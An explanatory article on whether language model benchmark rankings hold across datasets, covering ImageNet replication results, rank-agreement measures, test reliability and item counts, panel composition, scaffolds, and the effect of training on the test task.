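# Do language model rankings hold across benchmark datasets, and does adaptive benchmarking preserve them?

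## What does it mean for a model ranking to hold on another dataset?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. For a language model, a system that reads and writes text, the test usually consists of hundreds or thousands of questions, called items, with known answers. A grading program marks each answer right or wrong. A model's accuracy is the share of answers it gets right, and sorting the models by accuracy gives a ranking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric, so the same questions scored with a different metric are a different benchmark.

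A company that picks the top model on a set of school mathematics problems wants a model that is good at mathematics, including problems that aren't in the test. Readers likewise treat a benchmark's ranking of models as if it would hold on other tests of the same ability. The ranking's cross-dataset validity is the degree to which it does hold on those tests.

Running large models on thousands of items takes time and money, so researchers have also built shorter tests. In adaptive benchmarking, software chooses each item based on the model's previous answers, so different models answer different items. Whether the resulting ranking holds on other datasets is a separate question from whether it matches the ranking on the full benchmark.

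### ImageNet: the scores fell and the order stayed

The best-documented case comes from computer vision. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, which researchers competed to classify most accurately through most of the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, gave paid workers the original instructions, and kept 10,000 new images. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, ranked 64th on both test sets.

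Recht and colleagues found that later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. The team had expected that a decade of tuning against one test set might have inflated the later models' scores, but then those models should have lost the most. The drop more likely occurred because the new images were a little harder. The team also selected images from the same pool in three ways, based on how many workers had agreed on the category, and the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 2.1. In all three cases, a straight line still described the relation between old and new accuracies well.

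Recht and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of how this can happen, as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Give each image a difficulty *d* and each model a skill *s*. The chance of a right answer is Φ(*s* − *d*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy works out as

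accuracy = Φ( (*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every model's accuracy. But the expression rises with *s* for any μ and σ, so the models stay in order of skill. For example, if every item has difficulty 0, three models with skills 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 score 93%, 84% and 69%. If every item has difficulty 0.5, they score 84%, 69% and 50%, in the same order.

The argument assumes that a single number describes each model's skill. If one model is better at algebra and another at geometry, their ranking depends on the mix of items, and a dataset with a different mix can reverse it.

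Model rankings can hold even when the second dataset is very different from the first. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on the original data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, though the link was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for one set of tissue slides. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of 1,000 arbitrary categories that do not occur in ImageNet, filled it with noisy web images that no human had checked, and trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch. The best design reached about 60% accuracy, against 85% on ImageNet, but all nine ranked in the same order on both datasets. The chance of two random orders of nine matching is 1 in 362,880. Salaudeen and Hardt also fixed the tuning budget in advance, because an experimenter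 who knows the expected order can keep adjusting until it appears.

Their result is about designs that they retrained for each dataset, whereas people usually test a released language model on the second benchmark without retraining it. That difference can matter a lot. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other image datasets. When they trained all the networks on ImageNet with the same settings and then fitted a simple classifier on top for each new dataset, ImageNet accuracy correlated with average accuracy elsewhere at 0.99. With publicly available trained copies, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Those copies had been trained with different settings, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but greatly reduced accuracy on the other datasets. When Kornblith and colleagues trained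 the networks from scratch on each new dataset, the correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.29 on the seven smallest datasets.

Rankings also hold less well on practical tasks. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested 19 networks on six tasks, such as detecting melanoma and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy generally went with better results, but among those above 70% on ImageNet, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On the dataset for diabetic eye disease, changes to the training data still raised scores where newer designs did not, so the weak correlations were not simply due to the tasks being too easy to separate good networks from better ones.

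*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) concludes from this history that ImageNet supports claims about rankings much better than claims about error rates. That seems right, though the conclusion is more secure for AlexNet against its successors than for the order within the top ten. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* goes further and calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, but it also gives a reason for caution about language models. Developers train these models on huge web crawls, so testers don't control how much similar material was in each model's training data.

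### Measuring the agreement between two orders

Suppose five models finish in the order ABCDE on one dataset and BACED on another. Three measures of agreement are in common use.

Kendall's τ compares two rankings pair by pair. Five models make ten pairs. The two datasets order A and B differently, as they do D and E, but they order the other eight pairs the same way, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders average 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.52 means that the datasets order 76% of pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%. A τ of 0.5 means that three quarters of the pairs are in the same order, though it is commonly misread as half.

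Spearman's ρ works from positions. Write *D* for the number of places a model moves and *n* for the number of models. Then, again without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here four of the five models move one place each, so Σ*D*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Rank distance, a simpler measure, is the average number of places moved, which is 4/5 = 0.8. It equals ρ here by coincidence and, unlike ρ, is better when lower.

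| Order on the second dataset | Pairs reversed | τ | ρ | Mean rank distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACED | 2 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| BCDEA | 4 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| EDCBA | 10 of 10 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.4 |

In the second row, model A drops from first to last while the others each move up one. Because ρ squares each change in rank, that single large fall counts heavily and brings ρ to zero, while τ stays positive. So a τ from one study and a ρ from another are not comparable, even when both describe the same kind of data. Rank distance can also mislead, because it grows with the number of models. Randomly shuffled orders give an average distance of 1.6 places with five models and about 33 with a hundred.

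All three measures also treat the top of a ranking the same as the bottom. The rankings ABCDE and BACED have a fairly high τ of 0.6, but someone who wanted only the best model would pick A from the first and B from the second.

### Reliability, convergent validity and criterion validity

Psychologists have long had names for the different things a test result might agree with, and researchers on benchmarks have borrowed them.

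A ranking is reliable if repeating the test gives the same order. One way to repeat it is to run the same models on the same items again, which can change the results because many models answer with some randomness. Another is to draw new items from the same source, which is close to what the ImageNet replication did. An order that changes every time cannot agree consistently with anything else, so reliability limits every other kind of agreement.

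Convergent validity is agreement with another test of the same ability. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) applies this to rankings, which should correlate across benchmarks that purport to test the same skill. Desai and colleagues point out that psychologists compare a new test with one that has already been validated, but few if any AI benchmarks have been validated. So if two "reasoning" benchmarks disagree, one may be bad, or both may be sound tests of different things that people call reasoning. High agreement must also be checked for discriminant validity, which means that tests of different abilities should agree less. If a mathematics benchmark orders models just as a history benchmark does, its agreement with a second mathematics benchmark is weak evidence that it measures mathematics in particular.

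Criterion validity is agreement with an outcome that matters in its own right, such as success at a practical task. It is usually called predictive validity when the outcome comes later. In the ImageNet research, the six tasks that Fang and colleagues chose come closest to testing criterion validity, and the ranking held least well on them.

When datasets test the same ability, cross-dataset validity is convergent validity applied to the order of models. Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" for inferences from one benchmark to others, and "generalization" for inferences from the items in a test to unseen items of the same sort. Having enough independent items from a single source supports generalization, but extrapolation needs evidence from other datasets.

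### A short test can match its own benchmark and fail elsewhere

Someone who shortens a benchmark from 10,000 items to 100 can check whether the two versions rank models in the same order. This measures the short version's fidelity to the full benchmark, which is useful, but it doesn't test whether the ranking holds on another dataset.

Diddee and colleagues took benchmarks made for a particular skill or subject and, for each one, used a search tool to retrieve relevant items from a pool of more than 20 benchmark suites. They ranked eight models and calculated two τ values. The first compared the ranking on a random part of the dedicated benchmark with the ranking on the whole of it. The second compared the ranking on the retrieved items with the ranking on an equally large part of the dedicated benchmark. The first shows how much agreement is lost by having few items, and any further loss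 in the second comes from the items themselves. The gap between the two values was small for some skills, but for others the order of the models partly reversed, even though human judges had found the retrieved items at least partly relevant.

An invented example shows how much the two standards can differ. A full benchmark ranks five models B, A, C, E, D. Some of its items had leaked into the training data of B and E, which raised each of them one place. A second dataset that measures the same ability has no leaked items and ranks the models A, B, C, D, E. The benchmark also has two short versions.

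| Test | Order | τ with the full benchmark | τ with the second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | BACED | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Short version with leaked items | BACED | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Short version without leaked items | ABCDE | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The last version has poor fidelity but the highest cross-dataset validity in the table, higher than that of the full benchmark it came from. The faithful version has the same cross-dataset validity as the full benchmark because it ranks the models in the same order. If the second dataset had given DECAB, the exact reverse of BACED, the faithful version would still have had perfect fidelity, but its τ with the second dataset would have been −1.

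Without ties, the short test's τ with another dataset can differ from the full benchmark's by at most 1 minus the fidelity, which is the τ between the short test and the full benchmark. This is because only the pairs of models that the short test and the full benchmark order differently can change the τ with a third ranking. With a fidelity of 0.95, the cross-dataset τ can change by at most 0.05. In the table, a fidelity of 0.6 allowed a change of up to 0.4 in either direction, and the cross-dataset τ rose by the full 0.4.

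This matters for any method that promises rankings that hold better on other datasets. Such a method has to rank models differently from the full benchmark, because reproducing the same order cannot improve on it. But a different order isn't necessarily a better one. Ten items picked at random will also change the order through noise, which usually lowers agreement with any other ranking. Only results on another dataset can distinguish an improvement from noise.

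### What a claim about rankings has to specify

How well a ranking holds depends on which models are in it. Suppose two datasets both rank five strong models above five weak ones, but each orders the models within each group at random. The 25 pairs across the groups all agree, and about half of the 20 pairs within the groups do. The average τ is 0.56, although neither dataset carries any information about which strong model is best. The ImageNet correlations that shrank above 70% accuracy show the same effect.

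The claim also has to specify both datasets and the scoring rule. On ImageNet, models rank in largely the same order whether they are scored on their first guess alone or counted as right if any of their five guesses is right. But according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the gains between models diminished once experts allowed several correct labels per image. For language models, the rule might be plain accuracy or an ability estimate that accounts for item difficulty. If a new method changes both the choice of items and the scoring rule, and cross-dataset τ improves, we cannot tell which change was responsible.

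Two rankings can also agree by chance, especially when they cover few models. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those orders have a τ of 0.6 or more with any given order, so a result as good as the worked example above would occur by chance about 12% of the time. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), a study of language models in multi-turn conversation across European languages, reports τ values of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.00 between its own order of five models and four other rankings, and rightly labels them "descriptive rather than significant". For unrelated orders, the standard deviation of τ falls from 0.41 with five models to 0.16 with twenty and 0.09 with the 53 that Desai and colleagues tested. Even those 53 models provide less evidence than 53 independent ones would, because models from one developer's family tend to succeed and fail together. Desai and colleagues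 account for this by resampling whole families to compute their margins of error.

Noise, by contrast, makes two good rankings look less alike than they are. In the ImageNet replication, the network that came first on the old images fell to third on the new ones, and the one in fourth place rose to first, though the two differed little on either set. They scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the old images, with overlapping margins of error, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones.

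Agreement between rankings should thus be judged against what sampling alone would produce, not against perfect agreement. *STRABLE* (2026) reports a τ of about 0.86 between rankings of the same methods on random halves of its 108 prediction problems, which use tables of text and numbers. Both halves came from the same collection, so the 7% of method pairs that changed order reflect sampling alone. *STRABLE* also compares the τ for each field of application with the τ for random subsets of the same size. Six food datasets had a τ of only 0.27 with the full collection, lower than their small number could explain, but most other fields stayed within the range for their size. A τ of 0.8 between two language model benchmarks could likewise be close to the highest possible for one pair of datasets and well below it for another. Researchers can find out which by repeatedly sampling items from each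 benchmark.

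## How far do rankings agree across datasets, and why do they differ?

Two language model rankings can agree almost completely or hardly at all, depending on the datasets and the models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026), which reports one of the more discouraging results, tested commonsense reasoning in 23 models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). It used four well-known benchmarks. In WinoGrande, a model works out what an ambiguous word refers to, and in HellaSwag it predicts how an everyday scene would continue. Social IQA covers people's intentions and reactions, and Physical IQA covers the use of objects. Each benchmark also has a revised version, in which researchers reworded items or removed bad ones. Gevers and Daelemans then ran the same models on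 eight other tasks that need similar unstated knowledge, such as tracking a character's false belief or recognising sarcasm.

Three of the four revisions ranked the models in largely the same order as the originals, but WinoWhat, a rewording of WinoGrande, did not. The revisions predicted model rankings on the eight tasks no better than the originals did. The clearest difference favoured the original WinoGrande, whose ranking correlated at 0.88 with the ranking on False Beliefs, the task about characters' mistaken beliefs, compared with 0.35 for WinoWhat.

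Models moved about six to seven places on average between a commonsense benchmark and a task. Two random rankings of *n* models differ by (*n*² − 1)/(3*n*) places on average, which is 7.7 for 23 models, so the benchmarks predicted task rankings only a little better than chance. When the tasks were scored by accuracy, the average Spearman's ρ for each benchmark was between 0.25 and 0.38. Gevers and Daelemans also compared the top three models on a benchmark with the top three on a task, dividing the number of models in both top threes by the number in either. The highest average was 0.25, compared with 0.08 for random rankings. Sharing one model gives 0.2, so someone who picked the top three models on a commonsense benchmark could expect about one of them, at best, to be in the top three for the task.

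Correlations varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. They were strong for False Beliefs and for TRIP, which tests whether a model can follow physical events. Several were significantly negative for Implicature, which tests whether a model understands what a speaker implies.

A benchmark might predict a task only because bigger and better models do well on everything. To check this, Gevers and Daelemans computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree after removing the effects of other variables. They controlled for model size, model family and scores on three benchmarks of other abilities, including grammar and graduate-level science. No correlation stayed significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the benchmarks predict nothing beyond what these variables explain, because controlling for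 so many variables with 23 models makes the estimates imprecise, and some correlations stayed large.

They also tested whether commonsense scores help predict how an unfamiliar family of models will perform. They fitted a regression to five families and predicted the scores of the sixth, repeating this for each family. They measured the predictions by *R*², the share of variation in scores that they capture, which is negative when guessing the average would do better. For accuracy on False Beliefs, *R*² was about −0.28 using only model size and the control benchmarks, and rose to 0.48 with the most helpful set of commonsense scores added. On TRIP it rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The gain was smaller on Presupposition, which tests what a sentence takes for granted, and every prediction for sarcasm and for CEI, a test of social and emotional inference, had a negative *R*². Commonsense benchmarks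 therefore help predict how new models will do, but only on some of the tasks one might expect.

### Agreement is much higher among general capability benchmarks

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) found far more agreement. They tested 11 models on 15 benchmarks, five each in mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. For each benchmark, they averaged the Kendall's τ between its model ranking and those of the other four in its group. The averages ranged from 0.52 (AIME 2024) to 0.76 (OmniMath) in mathematics, from 0.71 to 0.79 in reasoning, and from 0.65 to 0.79 in knowledge.

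The knowledge group includes tests of emotional intelligence and instruction following as well as graduate-level questions, yet rankings agreed across its benchmarks about as well as they did across the mathematics benchmarks. The choice of models probably explains this. Within each of the four families, the largest model had between 9 and 48 times as many parameters as the smallest, and almost any test of capability will put models that differ so much in size in the same order.

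Desai and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, across 56 benchmarks. Rankings on two capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly when the benchmarks tested different concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as when they tested the same one. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated only weakly.

Rankings of recent models also agree closely across benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard that scored 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average ρ of 0.79. Four of the benchmarks are proxies for paid professional work or multi-step use of software tools, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

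At the other extreme, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran 15 models through nine published tests of persuasiveness. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average ρ was 0.25 across the eight tests that individually gave stable results.

These studies use different measures, but we can roughly convert between them. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, then τ = (2/π) arcsin *r* and ρ = (6/π) arcsin(*r*/2). The last column of the table uses these formulas to convert each average ρ to a τ.

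| Study | Models | Rankings compared | Average reported | Rough τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 11 | Benchmarks in the same domain | τ 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 general benchmarks | ρ 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Gevers and Daelemans | 23 | Commonsense benchmark and task, by accuracy | ρ 0.25 to 0.38 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
| Dementaviciute and colleagues | 15 | Eight persuasion tests | ρ 0.25 | 0.17 |

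Another large comparison, which the next section describes, found an average τ of 0.52 for models tested as released.

Using their search tool, BenchBrowser, Diddee and colleagues found model rankings that partly reversed between datasets. On questions about Hinduism, models near the top of a multiple-choice test fell nearly to the bottom on the HellaSwag items that the tool retrieved, which ask a model to pick the best continuation of a text. One of those items begins "How to learn about ancient hinduism" and hardly tests knowledge of the religion, so the human judges evidently applied a loose standard of relevance.

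### Too few items

A short formula gives the amount by which noise lowers the agreement between two tests. Treat each model's observed score as its true score plus random error. A test's reliability is then the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true differences between models. If the errors on two tests are independent, they don't add to the covariance between the tests, but they do add to the spread of each. The observed correlation is therefore

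observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

If two tests have a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.56, or about 0.67. This formula is for correlations between scores and is only approximate for ranks, because an error changes the order only when it moves one model past another. Under the same normal assumption as before, τ would drop from about 0.71 to about 0.47.

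Reliability depends on the number of items and on how far apart the models' true scores are. For *n* items it is *s*ᵦ² / (*s*ᵦ² + *s*ᵥ²/*n*), where *s*ᵦ² is the variance between models' true scores and *s*ᵥ² is the variance of one model's results from item to item. For items marked right or wrong, *s*ᵥ² is highest when a model gets half of them right, at 0.25. The table uses that maximum and gives the spread between models as the standard deviation of their true accuracies.

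| Items | Reliability, spread of 10 points | Reliability, spread of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The true figures would be somewhat higher, because all the models usually answer the same items and so share some of the sampling error. Even so, a hundred items can be enough to rank models that differ widely in ability but far too few to rank models that are close.

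Several of the weak results above come from very short tests, such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. In the study by Gevers and Daelemans, CEI had 31 items, and the tasks on dialogue about time and on indirect requests had about 60 each. Low correlations with those tasks are hard to interpret because scores based on so few items are noisy. But noise can't explain the whole pattern, since TRIP had only about 100 items and correlated well, while Presupposition had about 200 and showed no significant positive correlation.

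Dementaviciute and colleagues tested whether noise explains the disagreement. They estimated each persuasion test's reliability by splitting its items into random halves, then used the formula above in reverse to estimate agreement without noise. Even with the low end of each reliability estimate, which gives the largest correction, the average correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. Nearly all of the disagreement would therefore remain if each test had unlimited items of the same kind.

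Splitting items into halves misses some sources of error, though, because both halves share everything else about the test. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that keeps track of its progress and connects it to tools. The team analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. With *n*ᵢ tasks and *n*ₐ scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

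σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(model × scaffold)/*n*ₐ + σ²(residual)/(*n*ᵢ*n*ₐ)].

Here σ²(model) is the variance from lasting differences between models, and σ²(model × scaffold) is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. Adding tasks shrinks every error term except σ²(model × scaffold). If the two variances are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks it has.

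Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 on every benchmark. For rankings of the models themselves, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, the extra tasks would have raised it from 0.148 to 0.153. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems almost perfectly and still give little information about which underlying model is best.

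Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks helped much more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates against four agent benchmarks outside the set. Ranking models by a plain average of their scores gave a mean τ of 0.46 with the outside rankings. Ranking them by a statistical estimate of lasting strength, which adjusts for the scaffolds and tasks each model happened to get, gave 0.79. The comparison used no newly chosen items, so the improvement came from the scoring alone.

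I would not rely heavily on the size of that gain. Three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models. The fourth, on SWE-bench Verified, covered 20, and τ rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Two of the outside benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and τ²-bench, are also closely related to benchmarks in the original nine.

### A panel of closely matched models

How far two benchmarks agree depends on which models are compared. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks using results up to January 2024, and introduced BenchBench, a software package for such comparisons. The τ between Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and MT-Bench, another test of chat models, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. When the groups of models were small, the standard deviation of τ across random groups approached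 0.25.

Agreement was also lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among the same number of models drawn at random. The top three almost never matched across benchmarks. Part of this is noise, as the reliability table shows, but a narrow panel lowers the correlation even with perfect measurement. Suppose two tests correlate at *r* across a broad panel, and we keep only models whose spread on one test is *u* times as wide. If the relation between the tests is linear with even scatter, the new correlation is

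*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If two tests correlate at *r* = 0.9 and the spread among models falls from 10 points to 3, the correlation drops to about 0.53, even though the tests are no worse than before. The models now differ less in what both tests measure, so each test's peculiarities matter more.

The persuasion study fits this account. Agreement averaged 0.35 among the ten smaller or older models that the researchers ran themselves, and 0.00 among the five frontier models (the most capable ones) accessed through the developers' services. However, five models is a very small sample, and some of them refused certain tasks, which also lowered agreement.

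A broad panel of models, by contrast, raises agreement between benchmarks. In the data that Zhu analysed, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Part of the high average correlation therefore reflects the fact that newer models are better, which buyers already know. The weak agreement in the commonsense results is more striking because they also come from a broad panel, with models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which should have raised agreement.

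Agreement also depends on the reference benchmark. In Perlitz and colleagues' data, the second version of AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, had a τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. A developer could quote either figure as evidence that a new benchmark agrees with an established one. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from the full range, and comparing with an average of several suitable benchmarks. They also recommend reporting agreement separately for groups of neighbouring models, and judging a τ against what other benchmarks achieve with the same reference. Following their advice on models, references and thresholds together cut the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.10.

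Following this advice makes the estimate steadier but doesn't settle how to interpret it. Comparing a new benchmark with an average of existing ones favours a benchmark that resembles them. If the existing benchmarks all miss the same part of an ability, a new benchmark that covers that part will look worse.

### Differences in format, metric and scaffold

Two tests on the same subject may reward different behaviour. One may be multiple choice, while another may require an essay that a second language model grades. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

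Diddee and colleagues examined their reversed rankings and found three recurring causes, only the first of which is purely a matter of format. Sometimes the format or scoring rules had changed, as with the Hindu religion questions. Sometimes the same label covered different tasks. For "solving puzzles", the task was counting coloured objects in one source and helping with a crossword in another. And sometimes one source tested a skill directly while the other put it in a wider context, such as writing a short program in one and advising someone in a coding interview in the other.

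The choice of metric can change how well benchmarks agree, even when the models' answers stay the same. Gevers and Daelemans scored most tasks by both accuracy and macro-F1, which gives every answer category equal weight. A model that always picks the most common answer can have decent accuracy but will have a poor macro-F1. The average correlation between Physical IQA and the tasks fell from 0.38 with accuracy to 0.21 with macro-F1. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable because the second average leaves out one task, but the average fell for all eight benchmark versions.

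Agent rankings also vary with the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the order of the same models when the tasks and marking were also the same. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, with a very wide margin of error, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

There is also good evidence that test format only partly explains why rankings disagree. All the tests in the commonsense study used the same procedure, which measured the probability the model assigned to each answer option, and the rankings still disagreed. In the persuasion study, Dementaviciute and colleagues grouped the tests in 18 ways, 12 based on test design or scoring and six based on the task. The task groupings produced the largest differences in agreement, but with eight tests, none of the 18 groupings showed a significant difference after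 correction.

### Several abilities behind one score

Suppose model A answers 80% of algebra items and 60% of geometry items correctly, while model B answers 70% and 75%. On a benchmark containing only these two topics, A scores higher than B when more than 60% of the items are algebra, and lower when less than 60% are. Two benchmarks could therefore rank the models differently because of their mix of topics alone, with no noise and no difference in format.

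Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, showed that rankings within existing benchmarks depend on how the items are weighted. They grouped items on which the same models tended to succeed or fail, and then gave some items more weight than others. The models' answers stayed the same, but accuracy shifted by as much as 10% and some models moved by up to five places out of 14. The usual equal weighting is also a choice, and when models have similar scores, it favors those that do better on the most common kind of item.

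A pool of benchmark items can cover some skills much more than others. Diddee and colleagues searched a pool of 70,000 items for ones that test writing a function in Python, and a language model judged 87% of the results relevant, compared with 10% when they searched for the programming language Go. A "coding" ranking from such a pool would mostly reflect how well models write Python.

It is less clear how many distinct abilities language models have. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that a set of benchmarks needs both convergent and discriminant validity before we can trust that it measures one ability. Many current benchmarks lack discriminant validity. In addition to the results from Desai and colleagues, the commonsense study found that benchmarks matched to a task's subject predicted performance on the task no better than mismatched ones,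 and slightly worse overall.

Zhu approached the question in two ways and got different answers. Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores, supported a single general factor. Even when Zhu extracted three factors, the main one accounted for about 75% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. But three factors predicted the scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one did. For the four economic benchmarks, using three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1. Three factors predicted better than one with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

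These scores seem to reflect more than one ability, though the others are small compared with the general one. The general factor decides the order of a weak model and a strong one on nearly any benchmark. But when two leading models are about equal in general ability, a small difference in a secondary ability can decide which ranks higher, and the result can change with the dataset.

### Is disagreement a fault or a real difference?

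When two benchmarks rank models differently, either at least one of them measures poorly or the models really have different strengths. The correlation between the two rankings doesn't show which explanation is right, so finding out takes further evidence.

The simplest way to check whether a benchmark's unusual order is noise is to test the models on new items from the same source. AIME 2024 is a good candidate for this check. It had the lowest agreement of the 15 benchmarks that Qian and colleagues examined, yet it scored highest overall on their measure of benchmark quality, because it spread the models widely and larger models seldom failed problems that smaller models from the same family solved. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B came first on it with 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 problems, while Qwen3-32B came first on two of the easier mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's model may be better at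 hard competition problems, or it may have solved one or two of them by luck. A similar order on later editions of the contest would be evidence of a real difference.

Changing one feature of a test at a time can show what causes a repeatable disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues did something close to this with a test in which models must argue for false claims. Its ranking had an average correlation of −0.26 with the other reliable tests, but many capable models were declining the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs in which models argued as instructed, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, against a median of 63%, and the test's average correlation with the others rose to 0.38.

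The original ranking accurately reflected what the models did, including their refusals, but it was a poor measure of how persuasive they could be. Whether the test was at fault depends on which of these someone wanted to know, and a developer assessing the risk of misuse might well want both.

Predicting performance on other datasets is a stronger check, because a benchmark that captures a real strength another misses should better predict performance on further tasks that need that strength. By this check, WinoWhat's ranking was not an improvement on WinoGrande's. WinoWhat predicted False Beliefs much worse than WinoGrande did, and it had the lowest average correlation with the eight tasks of any of the commonsense benchmarks. Its rewording could have made the ranking more accurate by removing an unfair advantage for models that had seen WinoGrande's sentences in training, but these results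 don't support that.

Rankings can also differ because a benchmark measures something other than its stated subject. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, gives results that correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ's disagreement with the other bias tests is then better explained by its measuring reasoning than by real differences in bias.

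A repeatable difference between models' scores may not reflect a difference in underlying ability, even if it predicts results on similar tests, because some models may have been trained more on that kind of test.

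## Do rankings agree once every model has had the same preparation?

Developers often know what kinds of question a popular benchmark contains, and they can train a model on similar questions without seeing the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Some developers mix question-and-answer examples into the general text a model learns from, or rewrite part of that text to look like a test. Others try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that produces the best benchmark scores. A weaker model can then lead on one benchmark because its developer prepared it better, and lose that lead on another that needs different preparation.

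Training on the test task means training on other questions of the same kind as those in the test. It differs from leakage, where the test items themselves get into the training data and a model can memorise the answers. Researchers agree that leakage shouldn't happen, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the altitude training that left some runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City.

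To measure its effect, they compared 56 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention these practices around then. Given the same amount of computation in training, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team then fine-tuned every model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

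The team also created such a gap on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, and the copies then outscored the untouched originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When the team fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the lead disappeared.

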